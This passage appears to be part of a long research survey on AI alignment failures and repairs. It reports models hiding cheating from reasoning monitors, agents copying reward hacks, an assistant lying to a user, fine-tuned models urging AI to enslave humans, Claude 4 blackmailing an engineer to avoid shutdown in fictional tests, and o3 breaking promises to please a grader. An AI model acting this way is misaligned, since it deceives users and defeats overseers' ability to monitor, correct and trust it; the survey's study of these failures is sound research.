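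A model's written reasoning often reveals that it is cheating, so a monitor that reads the reasoning can be very useful. But Rogero cites research at OpenAI in which developers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, and models could then learn to hide their intentions while they continued to cheat. Developers who want to keep the monitor informative may have to leave its verdict out of training.

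When agents work together, a grader may also catch a cheat too late to stop it from spreading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with 20,111 agents, telling agents that work would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. A third of them cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". A team's grader therefore has to both reject cheats and keep them out of the shared record.

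Even an excellent grader is a proxy. It counts more attributes, but the theorem applies as long as one is missing. Better graders are still worth having because they let an agent reach a higher score before the proxy diverges from the true value. They may get harder to build as AI-written code exceeds what anyone can check.

### Limiting how hard the agent pursues the proxy

If a proxy is useful only up to a point, the agent could stop pursuing it there. In the example, the system would spend no more than eight hours on features. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain a related result from economics. When some of a worker's tasks are easier to measure than others, an employer may do better with weaker incentives for the measurable ones, because strong incentives pull effort away from the rest. A call centre that pays staff per completed call will get short calls, and may get better service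 from a flat wage.

It is hard to know where to stop. Eight hours is right only because the other two are needed for security, and a principal who knew that could have included security in the proxy. Without that knowledge she has to guess, and if she guesses cautiously, she loses benefits that a bolder guess would have gained.

Another approach is to limit side effects instead of effort. If the system may not change anything the proxy leaves out, security stays at two hours, and features can take up only the six spare hours. The system then stops at a true value of 2.77 without anyone choosing the stopping point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under this restriction, every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is an equal gain in true value. If the principal also keeps changing which attributes the system may trade against each other, the process can reach the best possible state.

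However, the agent has to hold constant many things that nobody has written down. Researchers have tried to avoid having to list them by penalising any large change to the world, but a robot that moves boxes has to change something. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves expect the idea to remain hard to implement robustly.

### Keeping the agent unsure of the goal

All these repairs leave the agent treating its current goal as final. An assistance game drops that assumption. Human and AI share one payoff, the human's, but the AI does not fully know what it is. It has to learn from what the human does and says, and it has a reason to ask questions and accept corrections, since both carry information about its own goal. (The same doubt can give it a reason to let people switch it off.)

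In inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017, an agent treats its written reward function as evidence about what its designers want. It infers which true goals would have led them to write that function for the situations they had in mind. The box-carrying robot trained in a room without vases, so its designers would have written the same reward whether or not they cared about vases. Since the reward is no evidence either way, a robot that plans cautiously across both possibilities goes around the vase.

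In the example with features and security, even a little doubt that only features matter helps a lot. Suppose the system assigns probability p to the true value being ln(a) + ln(b), and probability 1 − p to it being ln(a), so that only features matter. To maximise the expected value, it should give security 10p/(1 + p) hours. With p at 50%, that is 3.3 hours, and the true value is 3.10, close to the best possible 3.22. With p at 10%, security still gets about 0.9 hours, and the true value is 2.11.

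Doubt also gives the system a reason to ask questions. At 50%, learning the answer would raise the system's expected value by 0.26, so it should ask even if the question takes 0.05 of value from the user in time and annoyance. At 1%, the answer would be worth only 0.04, so the system stops asking and gives security six minutes a day. If security does matter, the true value is then −0.02. An agent that is sure of its model of people has no reason to listen to them, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has called the problem of fully updated deference.

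In an assistance game, an agent that has correctly learned what people want no longer needs to ask, and enough good evidence should lead it to the right goal if that goal is among the possibilities it considers. But the designers supply that list of possibilities, along with assumptions about how people's words and actions reflect their wishes, and they fail to think of everything, just as they do when they specify a reward. If no goal on the list includes security, then p is zero from the start, and more evidence can only make the agent surer of some wrong goal.

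They could instead require the agent never to let its doubt fall below some minimum, including doubt about things that nobody has listed. In the example, keeping p at 10% loses only about 0.10 if security turns out not to matter, and gains 2.13 over an agent at 1% if it does. In practice, though, the agent would hesitate over many harmless things and keep asking about security after the user has answered.

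## Misgeneralised values and how to repair them

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its specification has no gaps, as the watering machine did when it learned never to give more than 0.8 litres.

### Why a correct reward can teach the wrong goal

When several goals earn the same reward in training, the reward doesn't determine which one a model learns. In their paper on goal misgeneralisation, Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that arranges Alice's social life. Before the Covid pandemic she always met her friends in restaurants, so the assistant could have learned either "book what Alice prefers" or "book a restaurant", and either would have pleased her. When the pandemic comes, she asks for a video call. An assistant with the second goal tries to talk her into a restaurant anyway, falsely telling her that vaccinated people can't catch Covid.

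The reward does not settle which goal the assistant learns. The goal also depends on the assistant's inductive bias, the tendency of every learner to favour some rules over others. This bias varies with the design of the network, the training method and what the network learned earlier. Chance also plays a part, because training starts from random weights.

Bayes' rule gives a simple picture of how evidence and leanings combine:

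odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under goal 1 ÷ its probability under goal 2)

Suppose a learner is deciding between goal 1, "book what Alice prefers", and goal 2, "book a restaurant". It starts with odds of 1 to 4 for goal 1 because goal 2 is simpler. Alice's feedback is slightly noisy, and the booking she approves matches the right goal 95% of the time. When she wants dinner out, both goals predict with probability 0.95 that she will approve a restaurant. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 4 however many of these dinners the learner sees.

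One evening Alice has a cold, wants a video call and approves one. This has a probability of 0.95 under goal 1 and 0.05 under goal 2, a ratio of 19. The odds for goal 1 rise to 19 to 4, a probability of about 83%. A second such evening raises them to 361 to 4, or about 99%.

The same arithmetic shows why a more exact reward on the same training cases does not help. If Alice's feedback were right 99% of the time, each restaurant dinner would have a probability of 0.99 under both goals, and the ratio would still be 1. The extra accuracy matters only on evenings when the two goals favour different choices, where the ratio would rise from 19 to 99. Better graders can help a lot with misspecified values, but they don't help with misgeneralised ones unless developers also change the training cases.

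*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of the argument, that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce an agent that keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues a different goal there. The proof does not predict that this will happen, because the ambiguity alone does not determine which goal the agent will learn.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

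Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralisation only if the system competently pursues a goal other than the intended one and still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires. They consider a system capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief extra training, would get it to do the task well. Their definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

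In one example of goal misgeneralisation, an agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. In training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which does not count as goal misgeneralisation because the agent had lost the ability to navigate. When they swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. It scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

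Misgeneralisation can also happen without any change to a model's weights. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples of arithmetic. Each example contained two unknown quantities, which the model had to ask about before answering. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" Its instructions were to answer once it knew all the values, but the examples were equally consistent with always asking a question first.

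### The coin at the end of the level

The experiment with the moved coin comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which gave the first demonstrations of the problem in trained agents. The experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game with program-generated levels. The agent started on the left and had to get past enemies and obstacles. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward was exactly what the designers intended.

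When the researchers moved the coin from its usual place at the right-hand end to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently on its way to the end. Further tests suggested that it had learned to move right rather than to head for the wall there. An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so a raw success rate can mislead. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline that just ran and jumped to the right.

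Langosco and colleagues then kept the reward the same but trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Doing so in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin, and doing so in more levels helped further.

Another of their experiments shows a learner's bias directly. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of runs, excluding a few ambiguous ones, although nothing in the reward had favoured colour over shape. This would have satisfied a designer who wanted yellow things but not one who wanted lines, even though both would have trained the agent the same way.

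### Narrow training with broad effects

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) recreates the coin experiment with a language model. The right answer to every multiple-choice training question was A. Every answer was graded correctly, but the model learned to choose by position, and its behaviour also changed on kinds of data it had never trained on.

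*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a stranger effect, first reported in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But on a set of ordinary questions unrelated to code, it also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, up from 0% before the fine-tuning. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave violent advice. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

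Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralisation because the harmful behaviour is diffuse and does not serve any one goal. The training answers were also bad on purpose, so the specification was not correct. The breadth of the effect still looks like underdetermination. The 6,000 examples fit both "write insecure code" and "harm the user", and the training set had no examples outside coding to separate the two.

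A control experiment supports this reading. When users in the training data asked for insecure code, for example for teaching, the same code did not make the model broadly misaligned. Providing insecure code to a user who asked for it is helpful, so it is not evidence of ill will.

To explain why models learn the broad lesson instead of the narrow one, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite earlier work which found that the broad solution is more efficient and more stable for a network to learn. They tried to get round this by using different learning-rate schedules to train a model on risky financial advice, but no run both learned the advice equally well and behaved much better elsewhere. Betley and colleagues likewise doubt that stopping the training early would be enough.

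Researchers disagree about what the model has learned. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) treats the effect as ordinary generalisation from nearby examples and rejects the popular account that the model adopts an evil persona. Before fine-tuning, the researchers recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads a prompt, and used them to measure how far 822 test prompts lay from the average of the training prompts. The closer a prompt lay, the more evil the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation between distance and evilness of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). Models that the researchers only told to act evil did not show this pattern.

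Format mattered too. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content, the rate of misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. This counts against the idea that the model's character switches completely. But distance only predicts where bad behaviour will appear. It doesn't explain why a model that has learned to give bad medical advice becomes malicious, and not just unreliable, on nearby topics.

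Some of the misalignment that follows fine-tuning may come from models forgetting part of their earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused the most misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. Good chemistry answers give a model no reason to behave badly, so forgetting may explain the misalignment they caused.

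### Testing which goal a model has learned

Researchers moved the coin to find out what the CoinRun agent had learned. Similarly, they can test whether a language model has learned to pursue its grader's approval instead of what its developers intend by changing its belief about what the grader approves of. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind developed at Apollo Research and OpenAI. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other read the reverse. Both then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

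The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A model that followed the leadership's wishes would have moved in the opposite direction. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader grew during training.

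Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but the model might not have believed it or might have recognised a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that. Fine-tuning on documents reduces this problem. The result still applies only to the kinds of task tested, because a model may pursue its grader's approval when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.

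### Adding cases that separate the goals

The most direct repair is to train on situations in which the candidate goals call for different actions. In CoinRun, including such situations in 2% of training levels was enough for a large improvement. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent collected apples and could pick up shields to protect itself from monsters that chased it. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields long after they had destroyed all the monsters, because monsters had almost always been present during training. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not make this mistake.

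Training is less sensitive than Bayes' rule to cases that separate the intended goal from a proxy. Bayes' rule suggests that a handful of such cases should always be enough. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that always lay in the top right corner of a maze, it learned to go to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position within a region near the corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

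*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains how training can produce a policy that pursues a proxy goal when few training levels distinguish the proxy from the true goal. Training rarely finds the best policy, so the paper assumes that it stops within a margin ε of the best average score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let α be the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals. A policy that pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no greater than ε, training can therefore stop at this policy.

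For example, suppose that the intended goal and the proxy call for different behaviour in one training level in a thousand, and that training stops once the agent scores within 0.01 of the best score. An agent that ignores the cheese can pass. If the two goals call for different behaviour in nine levels in ten once the agent is in use, and pursuing the proxy lowers its score by more than 0.5 on each of those levels, the same agent loses more than 0.45 per level on average.

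Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an adversary choose the training levels. It looks for those with high regret, meaning a large gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner until ignoring it lowers the agent's score. They prove that an agent within ε of the best result against a perfect adversary will also stay within ε of the best score on any mix of the available levels. In their experiments, current versions of the method resisted misgeneralisation better than ordinary training did, but still failed sometimes.

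The proof assumes that developers can produce the separating cases and that the reward is right in them, but neither is guaranteed. A reward that works well in ordinary cases may well be wrong in unusual ones, which would bring back the problem of misspecified values. Every training set has features that never vary, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major war, and nobody can list them all. An agent can also create a new situation by succeeding. In a simulated forest, Shah and colleagues' agent got better and better at felling trees. This was the right thing to learn while the agent was clumsy, but it eventually cut down nearly all the trees.

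Another limit, according to Højmark and colleagues, is that a model that pursues its grader's approval and predicts the grader correctly gets full marks in every training case, however varied the cases are. They expect that more reinforcement learning will encourage this strategy because it works almost everywhere.

When developers cannot find in advance the cases that distinguish the intended goal from others, the system could look for them during use. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several goals that fit the training data and asking a person whenever those goals would lead to different actions. Alice's assistant would then have asked about the video call. But a system that acts only when all its candidate goals lead to the same action may hardly ever act, and one that follows the most probable goal again depends on its initial leanings.

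### Changing what the model learns first

If a model's leanings decide which of the goals that fit its training data it learns, developers can try to change those leanings. A language model gets many of them in pretraining, from text that includes a lot of fiction and commentary about AI systems that turn on people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters by comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on similar text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

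The models then answered thousands of questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The added documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions but not the second. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any fine-tuning.

| What the model read about AI | Situations like those in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
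| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data helped far more than removing documents about badly behaved AI. The effect also persisted through later training. After identical fine-tuning, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the added documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Developers do not have to restart pretraining, because adding the documents in only its last 1% gave most of the benefit. The drawback was a drop of 2 to 4 percentage points in average scores on tests of general ability.

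The models were small, and each question had only two options, so random choice would score 50%. The ordinary model scored 45%, so it had hardly any leaning to overcome, and some of the improvement may come from learning to recognise the safe-sounding option. The repair also failed against emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues say the best available defences against that are other methods, including inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour. This works on the same principle as the case in which users asked for insecure code.

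### Teaching reasons as well as rules

Developers can also tell a model which lesson to draw from its training examples. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic favours judgment over strict rules and tries to explain the rules it keeps. It gives the example of a rule to "always recommend professional help" when a user raises an emotional topic. A model that learned to follow this rule even when it didn't help the user might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the user. That conclusion could then affect its behaviour on other topics. Explaining the rule would make the model more likely to draw a better lesson from the same examples.

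*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., May 2026) describes attempts to fix a failure in Claude 4. In fictional scenarios where the model worked with tools on its own, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The paper attributes this mostly to a gap in safety training rather than a bad reward. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of chats without tools, and outside that setting the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AI characters behave.

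The first repair was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI system declining to misbehave in similar scenarios. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI system's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked at least as well, although it did not resemble the tests. This result is more convincing because a model trained on close copies of a test may learn only to pass that test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such copies, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

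Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AI characters. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

It is less certain that the reasons themselves made the difference. The examples with ethical reasoning were also better written and more carefully thought out. For the advice set, the rate rose back to 19% when one step was left out, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. The stories may work as the documents in Tice and colleagues' study do, by giving the model better examples of what an AI system is like. Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked equally well. They also do not expect the method to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

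### Examining what the model represents

All these repairs would be easier if developers could predict what a model will learn from a set of examples. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, one at a time, and measured how each changed the models' adherence to 66 values. They then tried to predict these changes. The similarity between two values' descriptions was almost no help, with a rank correlation of 0.05.

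Methods based on the model's internal activations did better. For each value, the researchers compared the model's activations on answers that supported the value with those on answers that opposed it, and took the difference. When two values had similar differences, training on one tended to strengthen the other. The best of these methods reached a correlation of 0.45. That is useful for choosing what to test, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained, so a developer could not rely on it to rule out a bad side effect.

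Researchers can also use activations to change a model directly, by finding an internal direction associated with misalignment and removing it. Li and colleagues tested this on a model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction reduced its misalignment, but removing a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code made the misalignment considerably worse.

Shah and colleagues hope that such tools will eventually let developers select models that give good answers for good reasons, which a reward based only on answers cannot do. They add that selecting models this way might instead produce one that deceives the tools.

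## What the principal cannot convey to the agent

An agent can learn the right goal and still not know what its principal wants in a particular case. Sometimes the principal has no way to express it fully, as when a patient has to report a complicated pain as a number from 1 to 10. Sometimes the principal could say it but doesn't, like a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and forgets to rule out a very long layover. And sometimes the principal does not know what the task requires. A shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries each payment, unaware that most of the payments went through the first time and that retrying them will charge customers twice.

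Asking the traveller about layovers would solve their problem. But the shop owner could not say whether the earlier payments went through, so somebody has to check the payment records.

### Wishes that do not fit into the message

The ten-point pain scale leaves an error that no improvement to the model can remove, and Mguni and colleagues also calculate how much that error matters for treatment. Let θ be the severity of the pain, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The right treatment intensity follows a bell curve centred on θ, with variance σ² representing unpredictable biological variation. The model receives only the reported number and predicts a bell curve of the same width centred on some value μ. Its loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, which here equals (θ − μ)²/(2σ²).

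With the best choice of μ, the scale's average squared error of 1/1200 makes the average loss 1/(2400σ²). The loss is about 0.04 if σ is 0.1 and about 4.2 if σ is 0.01. A coarse scale therefore causes much more loss when severity determines the treatment almost exactly than when patients with the same pain need quite different treatments.

The general version replaces pain with any family of tasks. Suppose a user may want any of K tasks, all equally likely, and that any response has a loss of at least δ on every task but one. Let B be the information about the task, in bits, that survives the wording of the prompt and the model's own processing of it. If requests from this family make up a share α of all requests, the average loss is at least

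α × δ × (1 − (B + 1)/log₂K)

whenever the last factor is positive. With 1,024 tasks, log₂K is 10. If B is 4 bits, the model serves the wrong task in at least half of these requests. For example, a user who explains the task completely four times in ten, and otherwise gives no clue, conveys 4 bits on average. The model then fails in nearly 60% of cases, so the bound is not far off.

A longer prompt raises B only if the extra words help distinguish the tasks. A photograph may help more, but the model first turns it into an internal summary of limited size, and later steps cannot use anything the summary leaves out.

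Mguni and colleagues call this loss the expressivity floor. They separate it from an objective floor, which arises when the model knows the task but is not allowed to give the answer the user wants. In their example, a clinician asks for the probability that a patient needs urgent care, and a safety rule caps the figure the model may give. If the true probability is 0.9 and the cap is 0.6 (made-up numbers), the loss is at least 0.23 however well the model understood the request. Only a higher cap would reduce that minimum. The specification is wrong from the clinician's point of view, but the developer may have chosen the cap on purpose, in which case the floor measures a disagreement between two principals.

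Both floors differ from estimation error, the gap between a system's average loss on a finite sample and its true average loss. Estimation error shrinks as the sample grows. Under the paper's simplest assumptions, quadrupling the data roughly halves the bound on this error but does not change the floors.

Mguni and colleagues conclude that language models cannot be universal problem solvers through prompting alone. This follows from their assumptions, but the same limit would apply to a human expert who received the same message. The theorem also gives no estimate of B for any real interface, and a page of English can carry thousands of bits. In practice, some tasks are also more likely than others. If nine users in ten mean the same thing by a vague request, a model that has learned this will be right nine times in ten without further information.

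### Human feedback as a channel

People also convey their wishes by grading a model's answers. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models this feedback as a two-stage channel. A person first forms a private judgement of the answer, shaped by their values, and then expresses it as a rating or a comparison. Information can be lost at either stage, and the narrower stage limits how much the whole channel can carry. Cao expects this to be judgement in most cases. For example, a rater who cannot tell whether a proof is sound conveys no more about its soundness with a hundred-point scale than with a thumbs-up.

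The resulting bound has the same form as the expressivity floor. It assumes a "separable codebook", a list of M possible targets (things the person might want), each with an action that suits it and does clearly worse for all the others. If the channel's capacity is C bits, the learner acts on the wrong target with probability at least 1 − (C + 1)/log₂M. Choosing the better of two answers conveys at most one bit, so with 1,024 possible targets and a single comparison, the learner is wrong at least 80% of the time.

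The size of the training set does not appear in this formula, and Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot overcome the limit. But the bound covers a learner that has to infer each target from one use of the channel, so more labels about the same target could help. Ten yes-or-no answers about the same wish could in principle pick out one target from 1,024. Extra labels are useless when raters miss the same thing every time, such as a flaw none of them can see.

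Cao adds that once a model has learned what the feedback conveys about people's values, further training tends to fit the raters' quirks. This is consistent with reports of sycophancy, in which models tell people what they like to hear, although the bound does not prove it.

### How much information agreement takes

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, asks how much information people and AI systems would have to exchange if nothing limited the channel. In this model, N agents, some of them human, have to agree on M objectives. For each objective their estimates must come within ε of one another, with a probability of at least 1 − δ overall. The agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and may start from different beliefs. Even so, in the worst case the number of bits they exchange must grow at least in proportion to

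M × N² × log(1/ε)

For one person, one AI system, a million objectives and an ε of 0.01, the bound comes to about 27 million bits, ignoring constant factors. That is roughly three megabytes, less than many photographs take up. The bound becomes impractically large only when the number of objectives is enormous. A world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ possible states, and if people's wishes for each state were unrelated to their wishes for the others, no exchange could cover them all.

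Nayebi infers that aligning a system with all human values is intractable. The inference is sound for values without any pattern, but people's values are highly patterned. Someone who dislikes cruelty dislikes it in a vast number of states, and one sentence conveys this. Nayebi's bound also covers information from every source, so a model that learned much of it in pretraining can need far less from its user.

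Nayebi also shows that agents with limited computing power that learn from samples will miss rare situations with high losses when the space of possible situations is large, and concludes that some reward hacking is then inevitable. For example, if a dangerous situation comes up once in a million tests, 100,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety instead of spreading it evenly.

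### Wishes left unsaid

The example of the traveller with the long layover comes from *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), an experiment on whether people convey their preferences better by describing them or by making choices. In it, 267 adults in the United States each chose between two lotteries 13 times, for example between a sure sum and a chance of a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.5, to make similar choices for them, and they could see their earlier choices as they wrote. Part of their pay could depend on the agent's choices, so they had a reason to write good instructions. Finally, they made 13 new choices, and the researchers counted how many the agent predicted correctly.

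| What the AI agent received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Written instructions added six percentage points to the 65% that the agent achieved without any information, and choices added nine. The difference between the two is small but statistically reliable. Two choices were enough to match the instructions, provided they were not easy ones. The agent also used the choices well, since a standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same data, did only slightly better, at 75%.

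The AI-written descriptions show that people's preferences could be put into words, though people had not managed it themselves. Their own instructions averaged 239 characters and often mentioned the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning, whereas the AI-written descriptions averaged 1,546 characters and used the term "expected value" more. This evidence suggests that most of the loss came from what people left unsaid, and little from the limits of language.

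Results varied widely between people. Choices worked better for 46% of subjects, instructions for 28%, and the rest did equally well with both. Choices had the greatest advantage among people whose decisions departed most from standard economic theory, perhaps because their preferences are harder to describe. Subjects could not tell which method suited them. When asked to pick one of the two agents to act for them, only 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

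### Requirements the principal does not know

Nobody can state or show a requirement they are unaware of. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), whose running example is the shop owner with the payment problem, introduces a benchmark called TiGanEval. It has 64 tasks, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Each task has five requirements that an agent could discover by reading the project's code or records, or by running experiments. The user's first instruction covers at most two of the five, and none in 39% of tasks. It may also include a mistaken belief about the cause of the problem.

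With the full instruction, the eight leading models in the test, none of them from Anthropic or Google, met all five requirements in 61% to 83% of tasks. With the partial instruction, their success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 64% to 11%, and MiMo-v2.6-Pro, which did best with the partial instruction, fell from 81% to 28%. The success rate is a strict measure, since an agent that meets four of the five requirements still fails. The average share of requirements met fell by less, between 23 and 43 points.

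How an agent treats an instruction makes a large difference. In one version of the test, the researchers told agents to take the instruction as the complete specification. In another, they told them to treat it as evidence of what the task required, inspect the project and ask questions when necessary, which raised the share of requirements met on the first attempt by 16 to 34 points. An extra planning phase did not help further, because agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

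After a failed attempt, a simulated user saw one consequence, such as an order charged twice, and revised the instruction. Agents could submit up to four times. The revisions helped, but no model did as well as it had with a full instruction. Agents often fixed the case the user complained about but still violated the underlying rule.

Models did worse on the research tasks. A broken payment module may fail visibly when the agent runs it, but a badly chosen control group produces no error message.

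These failures seem to come partly from poor communication and partly from a lack of ability. Supplying the missing requirements repaired most of them, so the agents lacked information. But the benchmark guarantees that this information is available to them, and a better investigator would have found it. Real projects offer no such guarantee. Liu and colleagues also examined 100 real sessions between users and coding agents, and found that 56% of first instructions left out something that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred only about half of the useful later additions from the project itself.

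### Whether alignment requires language

Because missing information causes so many failures, a way to convey it may be essential. *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2024) argues that robust value alignment requires linguistic communication. An earlier draft, *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), explains that alignment is robust when it is close enough to perfect for what is at stake.

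LaCroix's argument starts from the premise that AI alignment is a principal-agent problem. LaCroix argues that such problems come from differences in information, not conflicting goals, because a contract could control any agent that had no private information. The more complicated the missing information is, the richer the means of conveying it must be. Language is uniquely rich because it is compositional. The meaning of a sentence depends on its words and how they combine, so a limited vocabulary can produce an unlimited number of messages. LaCroix concludes that sufficiently complicated alignment problems cannot be solved without language.

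The step about contracts is the weakest for AI, because a contract works on an employee who already wants money. The watering machine that learned to give 0.1 litres too much had exact information about how much water the plant needed. Telling its makers about the fault would help only if they could retrain it successfully. LaCroix accepts in the 2026 paper on relative principals that a misaligned objective can be enough to cause an alignment problem.

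The argument also goes from saying that language is the richest channel to saying that it is a necessary one. Inverse reinforcement learning is an alternative, in which a system observes what people do and works out what reward would explain it. LaCroix objects that many different rewards fit the same behaviour, that people do not always act in their own best interest, and that asking people what they want is much faster. Ellis and Huang's results count against the last point, since two choices conveyed as much as written instructions. But lotteries are a favourable case, because a few numbers describe most of a person's attitude to risk, whereas it would take far more than two choices to convey what someone wants in a wedding speech.

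In the 2022 draft, LaCroix considers a device that reads a person's wishes directly from the brain, which would seem to make language unnecessary. LaCroix replies that thought may take place in a compositional mental language, in which case the device would use language too. This preserves the claim that language is necessary, but if every compositional code counts as language, the claim means little more than that complicated wishes need a rich channel. Mguni and colleagues' theorem is already a more exact version of that.

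Good evidence supports LaCroix's weaker claim that language is highly valuable for aligning values. Today's language models already meet the condition in the stronger claim, yet they fail most TiGanEval tasks when given only partial instructions. This is consistent with LaCroix, who says that language is not sufficient.

### Conveying more, or needing to convey less

When a wish does not fit into the available messages, the direct remedy is a richer channel. A pain scale with 100 steps instead of ten would cut the loss by a factor of 100, from 1/(2400σ²) to 1/(240,000σ²). But if the patient can distinguish only ten levels of pain, the finer scale adds nothing. She might convey more by describing what the pain stops her from doing. Mguni and colleagues also suggest external memory and exchanges in which the user can respond to the model's first attempt.

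Examples can convey preferences that people struggle to describe, provided the examples are informative. Easy lottery choices conveyed little because nearly everyone makes them the same way, just as the CoinRun agent learned nothing about coins from levels with the coin at the far end. Since people cannot tell whether examples or instructions work better for them, a system could collect a few choices, draft a description from them and let the person correct it. The quality of the draft matters, since descriptions that GPT-5.4 wrote in Ellis and Huang's experiment did no better than people's own instructions.

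A system that receives both examples and instructions also has to decide which to follow when they conflict. In such cases, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49%. Neither instructions nor examples should always take priority, because the instructions may be careless or the choices shown in the examples may be mistakes.

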